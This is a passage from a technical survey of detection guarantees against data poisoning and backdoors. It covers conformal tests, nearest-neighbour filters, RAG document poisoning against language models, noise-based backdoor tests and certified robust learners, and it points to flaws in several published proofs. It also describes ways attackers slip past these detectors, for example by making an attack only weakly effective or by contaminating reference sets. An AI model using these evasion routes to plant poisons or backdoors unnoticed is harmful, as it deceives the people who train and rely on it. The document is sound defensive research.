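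### What the proof establishes

Detection of an effective attack follows directly from the definition, without statistics or exchangeability. If the attack is effective at level r, the attacker's label has a p-value below r in the clean dataset, and every other label has a p-value of at most r in the suspect dataset. So for every label, the smaller of its two p-values is at most r, and the test must raise an alarm at any ε of r or more.

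An attack can succeed without meeting this definition, though. If the truck's 0.03 in the table were 0.30, "deer" would still have by far the highest p-value in the suspect dataset, so the attack would have worked. But the test's result would rise to 0.30, and there would be no alarm at ε = 0.05. Esfandiari and colleagues call such an attack weakly effective, and their theorem doesn't cover it at that level. The defender could raise ε to 0.3, but the limit on false alarms would then be above 50%. An attacker can therefore succeed without triggering the alarm by leaving the true label moderately plausible.

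The theorem also doesn't specify the share of inputs on which the attack has to be effective. If that share is q, the argument shows that the prediction sets have a label in common at most 1 − q of the time. This bound is below 81% only if q exceeds 19%, which is easy to achieve if every test input carries the trigger, but in ordinary use hardly any inputs would.

The theoretical bound 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 19% at ε = 0.1, limits how often the test raises a false alarm when both datasets and the input are clean. Esfandiari and colleagues compare their miss rates with this bound, but the proof limits misses only through its definition of an effective attack.

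Even as a bound on false alarms, Corollary 3.26 has a flawed proof. It assumes that two sequences are independent, though each consists of a dataset followed by the same test example. That example would have to be independent of itself. If it is a dog with probability ½, independence requires both sequences to end in a dog with probability ¼, but the actual probability is ½. The assumption can hold only if the test example never varies. The proof also needs each sequence to be exchangeable, which gives every example in it the same distribution, so both datasets would have to consist entirely of copies of the test example.

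The repair is simple. A false alarm can happen only if the true label is missing from at least one of the two prediction sets. Each set omits it with probability at most ε, so the probability that either does is at most 2ε, however the datasets depend on each other. At ε = 0.1 the limit becomes 20% instead of 19%. (The original figure also holds in one natural case, when the datasets are independent samples of the same size from one distribution and the defender processes them identically. For a given test example, the two sets then include the true label independently with the same probability c, and the average of c² is at least the square of the average of c.)

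Both versions assume that the suspect dataset is clean, but a defender also wants few false alarms on the clean part of a poisoned dataset. If the scoring network was trained elsewhere and the attacker has altered m of the n examples used for ranking, each p-value can move by at most m/(n + 1). Once the proof is fixed, the limit on the false alarm rate therefore rises only from ε to about ε + m/n, or from 10% to 11% if 1% of those examples are poisoned.

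### How the test performed

Esfandiari and colleagues tried the test on CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs, using a small patch as the trigger. They made each suspect dataset by poisoning a copy of the clean one, then ran the test on 500 triggered and 500 clean pictures held out of training. The table shows results at ε = 0.1.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
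| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 47.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.1% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 0% |

These are good results. The paper compares them with another defence, by Xiangyu Qi and others, which missed 1.7% on CIFAR-10 with 1.8% false alarms, and 0.2% on GTSRB with 0.4% false alarms. False alarms are far below the 20% limit because an alarm is raised only when every label fails, while the limit counts every case in which the true label fails. Lowering ε to 0.01 hardly changed the CIFAR-10 figures at 1% poison but raised GTSRB's misses from 1.4% to 14.3%.

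Misses are common where the attack only partly succeeds. At the lowest poison rate on CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 69% of triggered pictures and the test caught 52%. Some of that gap comes from pictures that already belonged to the attacker's class, which count as successes even without poison. The rest presumably comes from attacks that had only a weak effect.

The poison rates in Esfandiari and colleagues' experiments apply to each pass through the data, not to training as a whole. They put the patch on a new random selection of pictures in each of the 100 or 200 passes. The lowest rate, 0.002%, is one picture in 50,000, but at that rate the CIFAR-10 network was trained on the patch at least 100 times, on different pictures. A backdoor at that rate is therefore much less surprising than one from a single picture would be. At 1%, most of the dataset would have carried the patch at some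 point. By contrast, an attacker who plants poisons in a stored collection gets the same few poisons in every pass.

Their score divides the entropy of the network's output, a measure of its overall uncertainty, by the candidate label's own contribution to that entropy. Taken literally, this formula can rate a nearly certain label as odder than an unlikely one. If a network gives "truck" a probability of 0.99 and "deer" 0.01, with nothing left for other labels, "truck" scores 5.6 and "deer" 1.2. The limit on false alarms still holds, because it holds for any score, even one that doesn't make sense.

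Esfandiari and colleagues also tested Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack that did well against undefended networks in Han and colleagues' comparison. It makes small changes to training pictures so that the network misclassifies one chosen target picture. Esfandiari and colleagues trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, with 1.1% of the data poisoned, and the attack succeeded 35% of the time. At ε = 0.15, the test had 9% misses and 3% false alarms, which is encouraging for an attack that changes neither the target nor any label. But the models disagree on the target picture, so an alarm doesn't identify the training pictures that caused it.

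All of these experiments gave the defender a clean dataset identical to the suspect one except for the poison. In practice, a company might have a trusted dataset from last year and a suspect one from this year. New cameras or new kinds of truck could then make the prediction sets disagree even without poison, and the experiments don't show how often that would happen.

### Neighbours as the score

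A nearest-neighbour test fits easily into this framework because any measure of misfit can serve as the score. Shafer and Vovk's tutorial already used the distance to the nearest neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, brought the idea to neural networks. (Peri and colleagues' Deep k-NN, despite the name, is a different method.) For an input x and a candidate label j, they find the k nearest training examples at each layer and count those with other labels:

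α(x, j) = the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j.

With k = 75 and four layers, for example, the score runs from 0 to 300. They compared each input's score with those of 750 held-out examples, or 850 for GTSRB, and predicted the label with the highest p-value. That p-value, which they call credibility, is low when the training data offer little support for any label. Credibility averaged under 10% on inputs that they had distorted or taken from unfamiliar classes, while an ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. The method's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary network's on all three datasets they tried.

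Papernot and McDaniel wanted to catch odd inputs to a finished model, and they assumed clean training data. To filter poisons instead, a defender would look for neighbours in one trusted set, score a second trusted set to get the ranks, and score each suspect example with the label it came with. Papernot and McDaniel's formula omits the two 1s in the p-value above, but with 750 held-out examples and ε = 5%, this raises the limit on false alarms only to 5.06%. *RPP* also uses conformal ranking to set its certified detector's threshold.

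The k-th neighbour distance works just as well. Zhao and Saligrama (2009), in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, give each suspect example a p-value equal to the share of clean examples whose k-th neighbour is at least as far away as its own. The defender can then choose a false alarm rate instead of a distance threshold, which cannot be interpreted without knowing the scale of the latent space. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) likewise notes that a score is informative only when compared with the scores of other examples.

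### Where smoothness comes back in

None of this limits how many poisons the detector misses. A poison that lies among clean examples with the same label gets an ordinary rank, so any ε that catches it also discards much of the clean data. To show that a poison must rank high, the defender needs to know something about the data around it.

The Lipschitz derivation can supply a limit on missed poisons. Let the score be the share of an example's k = 100 nearest clean neighbours that have a different label, and suppose that ε = 5% leads to a threshold of 0.55. Consider a falsely labelled poison with a margin of 0.4, whose neighbours all lie within Δ/(2L). Its expected score is at least 0.7, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that it scores 0.55 or less is at most exp(−2 × 100 × 0.15²), or 1.1%. The test then has a limit of 5% on false alarms, which needs only exchangeability, and a limit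 of 1.1% on misses of this kind, which needs the Lipschitz condition. If the defender has guessed L wrongly, only the limit on misses fails.

Noisy labels link the two limits. In the earlier dataset, an ordinary vote flags the 2.8% of clean examples that have the less probable label. This 2.8% consists of 0.8% from the region where the more probable label has a probability of 0.99, and 2% from the region where it has a probability of 0.9. A defender who sets ε = 1% must raise the threshold until most of these examples pass. The 0.8% have the highest scores and use up most of the allowance, which leaves room to flag only a tenth of the others. A mislabelled poison in the 0.9 region looks like those others, so the test would miss it about nine times in ten. With ε set to 3%, the test would catch it but would also flag 3% of the clean data.

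Zhao and Saligrama similarly use ranks to control the false alarm rate, but they need further assumptions to prove that their test also catches as many anomalies as any test could at that rate. They assume that the clean density is smooth and nowhere close to zero, and that the anomalies come from a known density, such as one spread evenly over the whole space. An attacker has no reason to spread poisons evenly, and one using feature collision aims them at one spot, often in a crowded region where distances to neighbours are small.

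Smoothness also matters for limiting false alarms in particular regions of the data. Conformal prediction limits the average false alarm rate, but the rate can be much higher in some regions. If a rare breed makes up 1% of the clean data and ε = 5%, the test could flag every picture of that breed and still meet its guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

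Without assumptions, it is impossible to guarantee coverage at every point for continuous data unless the predictions are so wide that they are useless. If the distribution need not be smooth, it could behave differently at any one point, and no finite sample would reveal it. Barber and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee, which must hold for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. They prove that essentially no method does better than replacing the allowed error rate ε with εδ for everyone. For groups of 10% and ε = 5%, a poison detector using this method would need a threshold of 0.5%, so it would miss more poisons.

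### Ranking against known poisons

A defender can limit the probability of missing a poison without assuming smoothness by using poisons, rather than clean data, as the reference set. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, which trains on captioned images. The test clears a suspect pair only if its caption differs enough from those of the reference poisons to give a p-value of at most ε. If a poison is exchangeable with the reference poisons, the test misses it with probability at most ε.

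The difficulty is finding the reference poisons. Chen and colleagues compare how well each picture matches its own caption with how well it matches a text vector generated from the picture. The pairs with the largest gaps become the reference set. They then score each undecided caption by its average similarity to the reference captions, which works because attackers often write captions from templates about a single target. On CC3M, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, a threshold that caught every poison had an average false alarm rate of 5.8% across the attacks. At that rate, the filter discards between 11 and 12 clean pairs for each poison it removes. Choosing such a threshold also requires knowing which pairs are poisoned.

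The exchangeability assumption is much harder to defend here than for clean data. The reference poisons are deliberately the most extreme, so the remaining poisons differ from them in at least that respect. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss the general problem that a guarantee for a random example may fail for examples chosen by looking at the data. An attacker can also run two campaigns, one crude enough to fill the reference set and another with quite different captions. Chen and colleagues report that their method withstood attacks designed around it, but the attacker still controls whether the poisons are exchangeable.

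### Poisons that look clean one at a time

Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that effectively poisoned data can't be exchangeable with clean data. They leave open whether each poisoned example could still have the same distribution as a clean one.

Suppose half of all clean dog pictures show snow and half show grass. An attacker tosses a fair coin once to choose snow or grass, then contributes 100 genuine dog pictures with that background. Any one of them is as likely to show snow as a clean picture is, and it is independent of the defender's reference set, so it is exchangeable with the reference pictures. A conformal test that checks one picture at a time will therefore flag it no more often than a clean one. But if all 100 show snow, they may train a network to associate dogs with snow. A test would have to compare groups of pictures to detect that all 100 have the same background.

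A single conformal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of trusted examples, so raising any alarm at ε = 1% takes at least 99 of them, and at ε = 0.1% it takes at least 999. Many more can be needed when poisons are rare. Suppose 50 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, and a defender wants no more than 10% of the flagged examples to be clean, on average. Bates and colleagues show that a standard procedure for controlling this share works with conformal p-values, but here it needs p-values of about 0.0001, and so about 10,000 trusted examples.

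The trusted examples needn't all be clean. Bashari and colleagues show that contamination usually makes the test more conservative, because outliers in the reference set tend to have high scores, which raise the p-values of other examples. Even if all the contaminating examples had low scores, their formula puts the false alarm rate at no more than 11.1% for ε = 10% and a reference set of 1,000 with 100 outliers. But contamination makes poisons harder to detect. If 5% of the reference set consists of poisons that score higher than every clean example, a new poison of the same kind has a p-value anywhere up to 0.05, so at ε = 1% the test misses four out of five.

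Discarding the highest-scoring reference examples is a poor remedy, since it also removes genuine but unusual ones and makes false alarms more frequent. Bashari and colleagues instead have people check a limited number of them, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. This works for fraudulent transactions but would be less reliable for clean-label poisons, most of which professional annotators fail to recognise.

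Esfandiari and colleagues wonder whether some class of poisons provably requires clean data to detect. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of cats in hats comes close, since no one can tell from the pictures alone whether an attacker added them. With a trusted collection in which cats rarely wear hats, one could at least tell that something had changed.

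## Which detection guarantees already exist, and what do they assume?

Clean data can limit false alarms, but limiting misses requires a further assumption. Researchers have proved detection guarantees for documents, finished models and test inputs, and each proof uses its own substitute for a smooth label probability. Some proofs assume a gap, while others get a Lipschitz bound from added noise or from the design of the network. Other methods guarantee the model's predictions without trying to find the poisoned data.

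### A gap between true and false documents

Many chatbots retrieve documents from a database and pass them to a language model along with the user's question. An attacker who can write to the database can plant a document that gives a false answer. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters the retrieved documents by comparing them with one another. The defender's problem is much the same as with training data, since the documents used for comparison may themselves be poisoned.

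A separate encoder produces one vector for the question alone and another for the question with each document. The difference between the two shows how that document shifts the encoder towards an answer. The filter keeps the coordinates that respond most and shortens unusually long difference vectors. It then subtracts the average of these vectors, because every document on a topic shifts the encoder in roughly the same way. Next, it measures the cosine distance between vectors, which is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Each document's score combines its average distance to its nearest neighbours with its distance to the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the vectors is smallest.

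The theorem assumes that poisoned documents make up less than half of those retrieved. It also assumes that the benign ones point in similar directions, with no two more than some distance w apart, and that every poisoned document is at least a distance γ from every benign one.

The lemma about neighbours is the part closest to a k-nearest-neighbours test. With ten retrieved documents, the filter uses k = 4. Suppose three of the ten are poisoned. A benign document has six other benign documents within w, so its four nearest neighbours are at most w away on average. A poisoned document could have the two other poisons right on top of it, but its remaining two neighbours must be benign and at least γ away. Its average is therefore at least γ/2. In general, if m of the neighbours can be poisons,

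average distance for a poison ≥ (k − m)γ/k.

The neighbour distances separate the two groups whenever this exceeds w. γ has to be larger than w if there is one poisoned document, and more than four times w if there are four (m = 3).

The geometric median also becomes less reliable as poisons are added. With one poison in ten documents, its distance from the benign vectors' average is at most 1.25 times their spread, which is the largest straight-line distance between any two of them. With four, the limit is five times the spread. If γ is large enough to outweigh both effects, the filter is guaranteed to pass five documents to the language model, all of them benign. It always discards the other five, so with one poison in ten, it also discards four benign documents.

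The difficulty lies in justifying γ. Quan and colleagues write that a false claim leaves a trace in the encoder's vectors that rewording can't erase, but their theorem assumes this trace rather than deriving it, and they don't expect the gap to hold for every false document. One of their planted documents says that the cerebellum houses the centres controlling the heart and blood vessels. A true document could use the same sentence with "medulla oblongata" in place of "cerebellum", and an encoder that was not very sensitive to the difference would give the two documents similar vectors.

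The gap γ would have to come from a smoothness argument. Suppose some function of the vectors, scaled to length 1, equals 1 for documents supporting the true answer and 0 for those supporting the attacker's. If that function is Lipschitz with constant L, the two kinds of document are at least 1/L apart in straight-line distance, so γ is at least 1/(2L²). With L = 2, γ is at least 0.125. This is the same gap that followed from noiseless labels earlier, but it still has to be shown that such a function exists for a real encoder.

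The theorem also requires the average of the benign vectors to be longer than 1.25 times the benign spread, which is stricter than it looks. Because the filter subtracts the overall average, the ten vectors add up to zero. If one is a poison, the average of the nine benign vectors is only a ninth as long as the poison's vector, so the benign spread must be below about 9% of the length of the poison's vector. If all ten documents are benign, their average is exactly zero and the assumption fails, but then there is no poison to detect. The defender can't check this condition directly without knowing which documents are poisoned.

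The filter works well anyway. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, with one poisoned document in ten, the Mistral-7B language model gave the attacker's answer 60% of the time without the filter and 9% with it. On Natural Questions, the filter cut the rate from 40% to 4%. Without any attack, filtering left Mistral-7B's accuracy on MS-MARCO unchanged but reduced Llama-3.1-8B's on HotpotQA from 76% to 61%. With four poisoned documents in ten, the attacker's answers outnumbered correct ones. Quan and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned documents being close to a majority, but four out of ten is still a minority. Based on the lemma, a more specific reason may be that the gap now has to be four times as wide.

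(In one of their examples, the poisoned documents score 3.96 and 3.92. The published formula can't give a score above 2, so the program they ran must differ from it somehow.)

### Smoothness from added noise

A defender can sometimes smooth a function instead of assuming that it is smooth. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, do this to test whether a trained classifier contains a backdoor. They take one picture from each class, make 1,024 copies of it with different Gaussian noise, and record how often the classifier gives each label. They average these frequencies over the pictures and take the largest average. For a clean classifier with four classes, the result should be near ¼, because each picture mostly keeps its own label. A backdoored classifier tends to give the attacker's label to more of every picture's noisy copies, so the result is higher.

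The guarantee depends on the length Δ_T of the trigger (how far it moves a picture in pixel space) and on how well the trigger survives noise. Let π be the lowest probability, over the chosen pictures, that a noisy picture with the trigger gets the attacker's label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and s the threshold for an alarm. Detection is certain if

Δ_T < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 1, π = 0.95 and s = 0.6, every trigger shorter than 1.39 sets off the alarm. If noise disrupts the trigger more, so that π = 0.8, the limit falls to 0.59.

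The proof uses the fact that moving a picture by a distance d shifts the distribution of its copies with Gaussian noise by d, which can lower the probability of any label from π to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − d/σ). For example, with σ = 1 and a trigger of length 1, if a noisy dog with the trigger is labelled "deer" 95% of the time, a noisy dog without it must be labelled "deer" at least 74% of the time. So Φ⁻¹ of the label's probability is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, whatever the classifier. The defender knows this constant exactly because they chose the noise.

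This does not carry over to a vote among neighbours, because the noise smooths the classifier's outputs but does not change the clean label probability η. The defender also cannot check π and Δ_T, which are properties of the attack.

The defender sets the threshold by conformal ranking, using classifiers trained on a small clean dataset. The limit on false alarms holds only if these classifiers score at least as high as properly trained clean ones, which they did in tests. Xiang and colleagues also allow the defender to discard some of the highest calibration scores. If ε = 5% and the defender discards a fifth of the scores, the limit on false alarms rises to about 24%.

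With 50 random triggers of length at most 0.75 on each dataset, the test caught 98% of backdoored classifiers on CIFAR-10 and certified all of those catches, with a 6% false alarm rate. On Tiny ImageNet, it caught 72% and certified 40%, with a 10% false alarm rate. Small stickers were harder to certify because they change a few pixels a lot. On GTSRB, the test caught 90% of those backdoors but certified only 15%. The test doesn't work against WaNet, an attack that warps pictures slightly, because noise destroys its trigger. For the same reason, a defender can disable much of the attack by adding noise to inputs and taking a majority vote over the answers.

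*RPP* applies a similar idea to individual training examples. It trains a preliminary classifier on the suspect data, adds noise to each picture a few times, and measures the largest change in any label's probability. A trigger that survives noise keeps the prediction stable, so the test flags pictures whose predictions change unusually little.

The stated theorem guarantees detection when the trigger is longer than a certain bound, which is the opposite of the condition for finished classifiers. The proof shows only that a poison with a low score must have a long trigger, but the guarantee needs the converse, that a long trigger produces a low score. A long but fragile trigger is a counterexample. If noise destroys its effect, the prediction changes a lot, so the score is high and the test doesn't flag the picture.

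In the valid direction, the argument gives a limit on the test. Suppose σ = 1, a trigger raises the probability of the attacker's label to 0.99, and a noisy picture without the trigger has a 1% chance of that label. If the test flags scores up to 0.05, any such trigger shorter than about 3.9 must have an expected score above the threshold. Guaranteeing detection would require assuming that predictions on poisons are stable under noise, which is nearly the same as assuming that the test works.

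The limit on false alarms has a better foundation, but the false alarm rate exceeded it in the experiments. With 100 clean calibration pictures and ε = 5%, the limit is about 6%, while the measured rate reached 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet. A likely reason is that the preliminary classifier had trained on the suspect pictures but not on the calibration ones, which breaks exchangeability and can make clean pictures look suspiciously stable.

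*RPP*'s practical results are stronger than its theorem. When the largest class in CIFAR-10 was twice the size of the others, its detector caught between 87% and 97% of poisons from ten attacks. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the others, it caught between 52% and 100%, but several older detectors caught almost nothing.

### The best test for a known attack

Xun Xian and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, propose a detector that checks inputs to a trained model that may contain a backdoor. Like a conformal test, it controls false alarms by setting its threshold from scores on clean validation data. For some simple models of the data, they also derive the rule that catches the most backdoored inputs at a given false alarm rate.

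The best rule compares how likely an input is under the attack with how likely it is in clean data. A defender doesn't know the likelihood under the attack, so the practical version measures only how unusual the input's latent vector is. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the clean average relative to the data's spread in each direction. If clean vectors typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a distance of 5 from the average is ordinary in the first direction and very unusual in the second.

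Unlike a neighbour test, this method describes the clean data with one average and one set of spreads, so it needs far fewer examples because it has no local neighbourhoods to fill. But the limit on misses doesn't carry over from the simple models to real networks. A trigger can go undetected if it moves vectors along a direction in which clean data already vary widely.

### Smoothness built into the classifier

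An adversarial input is an ordinary input that an attacker has changed slightly at test time to make a classifier get it wrong. The training data may be clean. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that a classifier can't make confident predictions on such inputs if it is smooth and the change is small.

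Here a prediction's margin q is the classifier's highest score minus its second highest. Suppose the classifier has Lipschitz constant L and the attacker changes a dog picture x by at most ε, giving a picture x̂ that the classifier calls a fish. Before the change, "dog" led "fish" by at least q(x). Afterwards, "fish" leads "dog" by at least q(x̂). The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 × Lε, so

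q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 × Lε.

The defender doesn't have the original picture, but that picture's margin can't be negative. Flagging every input with a margin at or below √2 × Lε therefore catches every successful attack within the limit. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71.

For an ordinary network, nobody knows a useful value of L. SortNet, a design that restricts what the network can compute, guarantees L = 1. With this guarantee, the test caught every attack on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged 10.5% of clean pictures at ε = 0.1, 58.5% at ε = 0.5 and 95% at ε = 1. Zhang and colleagues report large improvements over checking whether SortNet's certified radius is below ε, which flagged 22% at ε = 0.1. By their formulas, the two checks are the same if they use the same constants, so the improvement probably comes from different constants.

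For standard networks, L is estimated near each input by searching for a small change that alters the prediction. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, both versions of the detector caught every attack tried and flagged about 30% of clean pictures. For about three quarters of the attacks, the local estimate was high enough for the proof to apply. But checking this requires the original picture, which a defender doesn't have, so the defender can't tell whether the guarantee covers a particular input.

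Attackers who knew about the detector reduced that covered share to 9% for both versions, although the detector still caught all their inputs. A more thorough search for L brought the share back up to 98% for one version and 78% for the other. Estimates of η's smoothness from clean examples have the same weakness.

Part of this result also applies to backdoors, because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained and so holds for a poisoned one. If a trigger of length at most ε changes the prediction for a picture of a truck to "deer", the new prediction must have a small margin, and the test flags it. A network with a small L can't learn to respond confidently to a short trigger. However, the main experiments with *RPP* used triggers of length at least 0.8, and protecting SortNet against triggers of length 1 would mean rejecting 95% of clean pictures.

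The result is less useful for training data than it might seem. A poison comes with a label, so the defender can check that label without knowing L. If a dog image has been altered so that it lands among the fish, a classifier trained on trusted data can expose it by predicting a label other than "dog". A clean-label backdoor poison doesn't have to cross any decision boundary, and it can keep a large margin for its own label.

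### Safe predictions from poisoned data

A defender who only needs correct answers may not have to find the poisons. Suppose a k-nearest-neighbours classifier labels a new picture by a vote among k = 100 training examples, with 70 votes for "fish", 20 for "dog" and 10 for other labels. At worst, one poison replaces a "fish" vote with a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead by two. After 24 such replacements, "fish" still wins by 46 to 44, so 24 poisons cannot change the prediction, wherever the attacker puts them.

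*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves a general guarantee for nearest-neighbour voting. If the winning label leads the runner-up by g votes, an attacker cannot alter the result by adding, removing or changing up to ⌈g/2⌉ − 1 training examples, where ⌈g/2⌉ is g/2 rounded up. Depending on how ties are broken, the limit may be one higher. The proof assumes a limit on the number of poisons and a fixed distance measure, but nothing about η, density or dimension.

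The defender can also compute the guarantee from the poisoned data. If "fish" leads by 50 votes in that data, undoing up to 24 changes can't alter the winner, so the clean data would have given the same answer. This shows that the attacker didn't cause the answer, but not that "fish" is correct or which votes are false.

Other certified methods combine the votes of separately trained models. One poisoned example can corrupt several of these models, whereas in nearest-neighbour voting it can change only one vote. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a method is guaranteed to classify correctly despite the attack. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, a nearest-neighbour variant that counts all neighbours within a fixed radius had a certified accuracy 22.9% higher than one of the other methods and 40.8% higher than another. Part of the gain came from considering several test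 pictures together, since an attacker with enough poisoned examples to change either of two predictions may not have enough to change both.

The representation matters here too. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, measuring distances between CLIP vectors instead of pixels improved certified accuracy by 43%. Withstanding 500 poisons requires a lead of about 1,000 votes, so k has to be at least that large, and φ has to place many pictures of the same class close together. As with the label vote test, the encoder has to be free of poison.

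Jia and colleagues' bound can also strengthen the label vote test. Suppose "fish" leads by 21 votes among the neighbours of a training example labelled "dog", and the attacker has changed at most ten other examples. The test would have flagged this example on clean data too. The attacker therefore can't have caused the flag by surrounding a good example with poisons, though the example might still be unpoisoned and have an unusual label.

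In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wenxiao Wang, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi (2022) propose that if accurate prediction takes at least n clean examples, any method trained on N examples can tolerate only N/n poisons, up to a constant factor. They prove this in several cases but not in general.

Suppose a rare traffic sign appears in ten of 50,000 pictures. A learner would need about 5,000 random pictures to expect to see it once, so N/n is about 50,000/5,000, or 10. If someone added ten false examples, they would match the genuine ones in number, and a learner without other knowledge couldn't tell which ten were genuine. The same limit applies to detectors, because a detector that removed all the false examples and kept the genuine ones would make accurate prediction possible again. Better representations or stronger assumptions help by lowering n.

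The conjecture also suggests a defence that splits the data into about N/n groups, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Each group is large enough to learn from, and an attacker has to spoil about half of the groups to change the result.

### Guaranteeing that the answer is correct

A prediction that the attacker can't change may still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues, 2022) guarantees correctness by assuming that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules. The learner considers every rule in the class that disagrees with no more training labels than the attacker could have corrupted. The true rule must be among them. If all these rules give a new picture the same label, that label is correct. Otherwise, the learner gives no guarantee.

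The earlier example had ten clean frogs (0 to 9), ten clean airplanes (20 to 29) and seven further examples labelled "frog", four of them poisons near 24.5. Suppose the defender knows that one cut separates all frogs from all airplanes, and that at most six labels are corrupt. A cut is then allowed if it conflicts with at most six labels. Any cut between 9 and 21 conflicts with five or six. So does any cut between 24.5 and 26, which puts the poisons on the frog side along with some genuine airplanes, whose labels then count as errors. Every allowed cut labels a new picture at 5 "frog" and one at 27 "airplane". The allowed cuts give different labels at 23, so the learner abstains there.

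The method gives no useful guarantee when the class of rules is too flexible. A large neural network, for example, can fit the training labels and still give a new picture either label. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Avrim Blum and Donya Saless, 2024) addresses this by also assuming a limit on how complex the true rule is. The guarantee then depends on that limit as well as on the number of corrupted examples.

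A gap between classes is one natural limit on complexity, and it lets the learner use neighbours again. Suppose clean frogs and airplanes are always at least 10 apart on the line, which for noiseless labels means that η is Lipschitz with L = 0.1. Suppose also, as before, that at most six examples are corrupt. If more than six examples labelled "airplane" lie within 10 of a new clean picture, at least one of them is clean, so the picture can't be a frog. All ten clean airplanes lie within 10 of a new picture at 23, so the learner can answer "airplane" there, whereas it was undecided with the single cut.

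The same count can find false labels. The mislabelled airplane at 22.4 and all four poisons are labelled "frog" but have ten airplanes within 10, so their labels must be false. The count flags no clean examples. This detection guarantee needs a gap wide enough to hold more clean neighbours than there are poisons, and reliable values for both the gap and the number of poisons. It doesn't need a majority among the neighbours or a limit on how tightly the poisons cluster.

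The table sets the assumptions beside the guarantees.

| Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Can the defender check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | Benign majority, tightly grouped benign documents, gap γ | No poisoned document reaches the language model | Not without knowing which documents are poisoned |
| Xiang and colleagues | Short trigger that survives noise | An alarm for the backdoored classifier | No, they concern the attack |
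| *RPP* | Long trigger (stated); exchangeable clean data | Stated detection guarantee doesn't follow; limit on false alarms does | Clean data partly; trigger no |
| Xian and colleagues | Representative clean validation data | Limit on false alarms; best detection only in simple models | Partly |
| Zhang and colleagues | Known L, change of at most ε | Every successful attack within ε flagged | L yes, for special networks; ε no |
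| Jia and colleagues | Limited number of poisons, fixed φ | Prediction unchanged by the attack | Vote lead yes; number of poisons no |
| Wang and colleagues | n clean examples needed to learn | Conjectured limit of about N/n poisons for any defence | n only roughly |
| Balcan and colleagues | True rule in a known class, limited corruption | Prediction correct, or no guarantee given | Not from the poisoned data alone |
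| Blum and Saless | The same, with a limit on the rule's complexity | Prediction correct under that limit, or no guarantee given | Not from the poisoned data alone |
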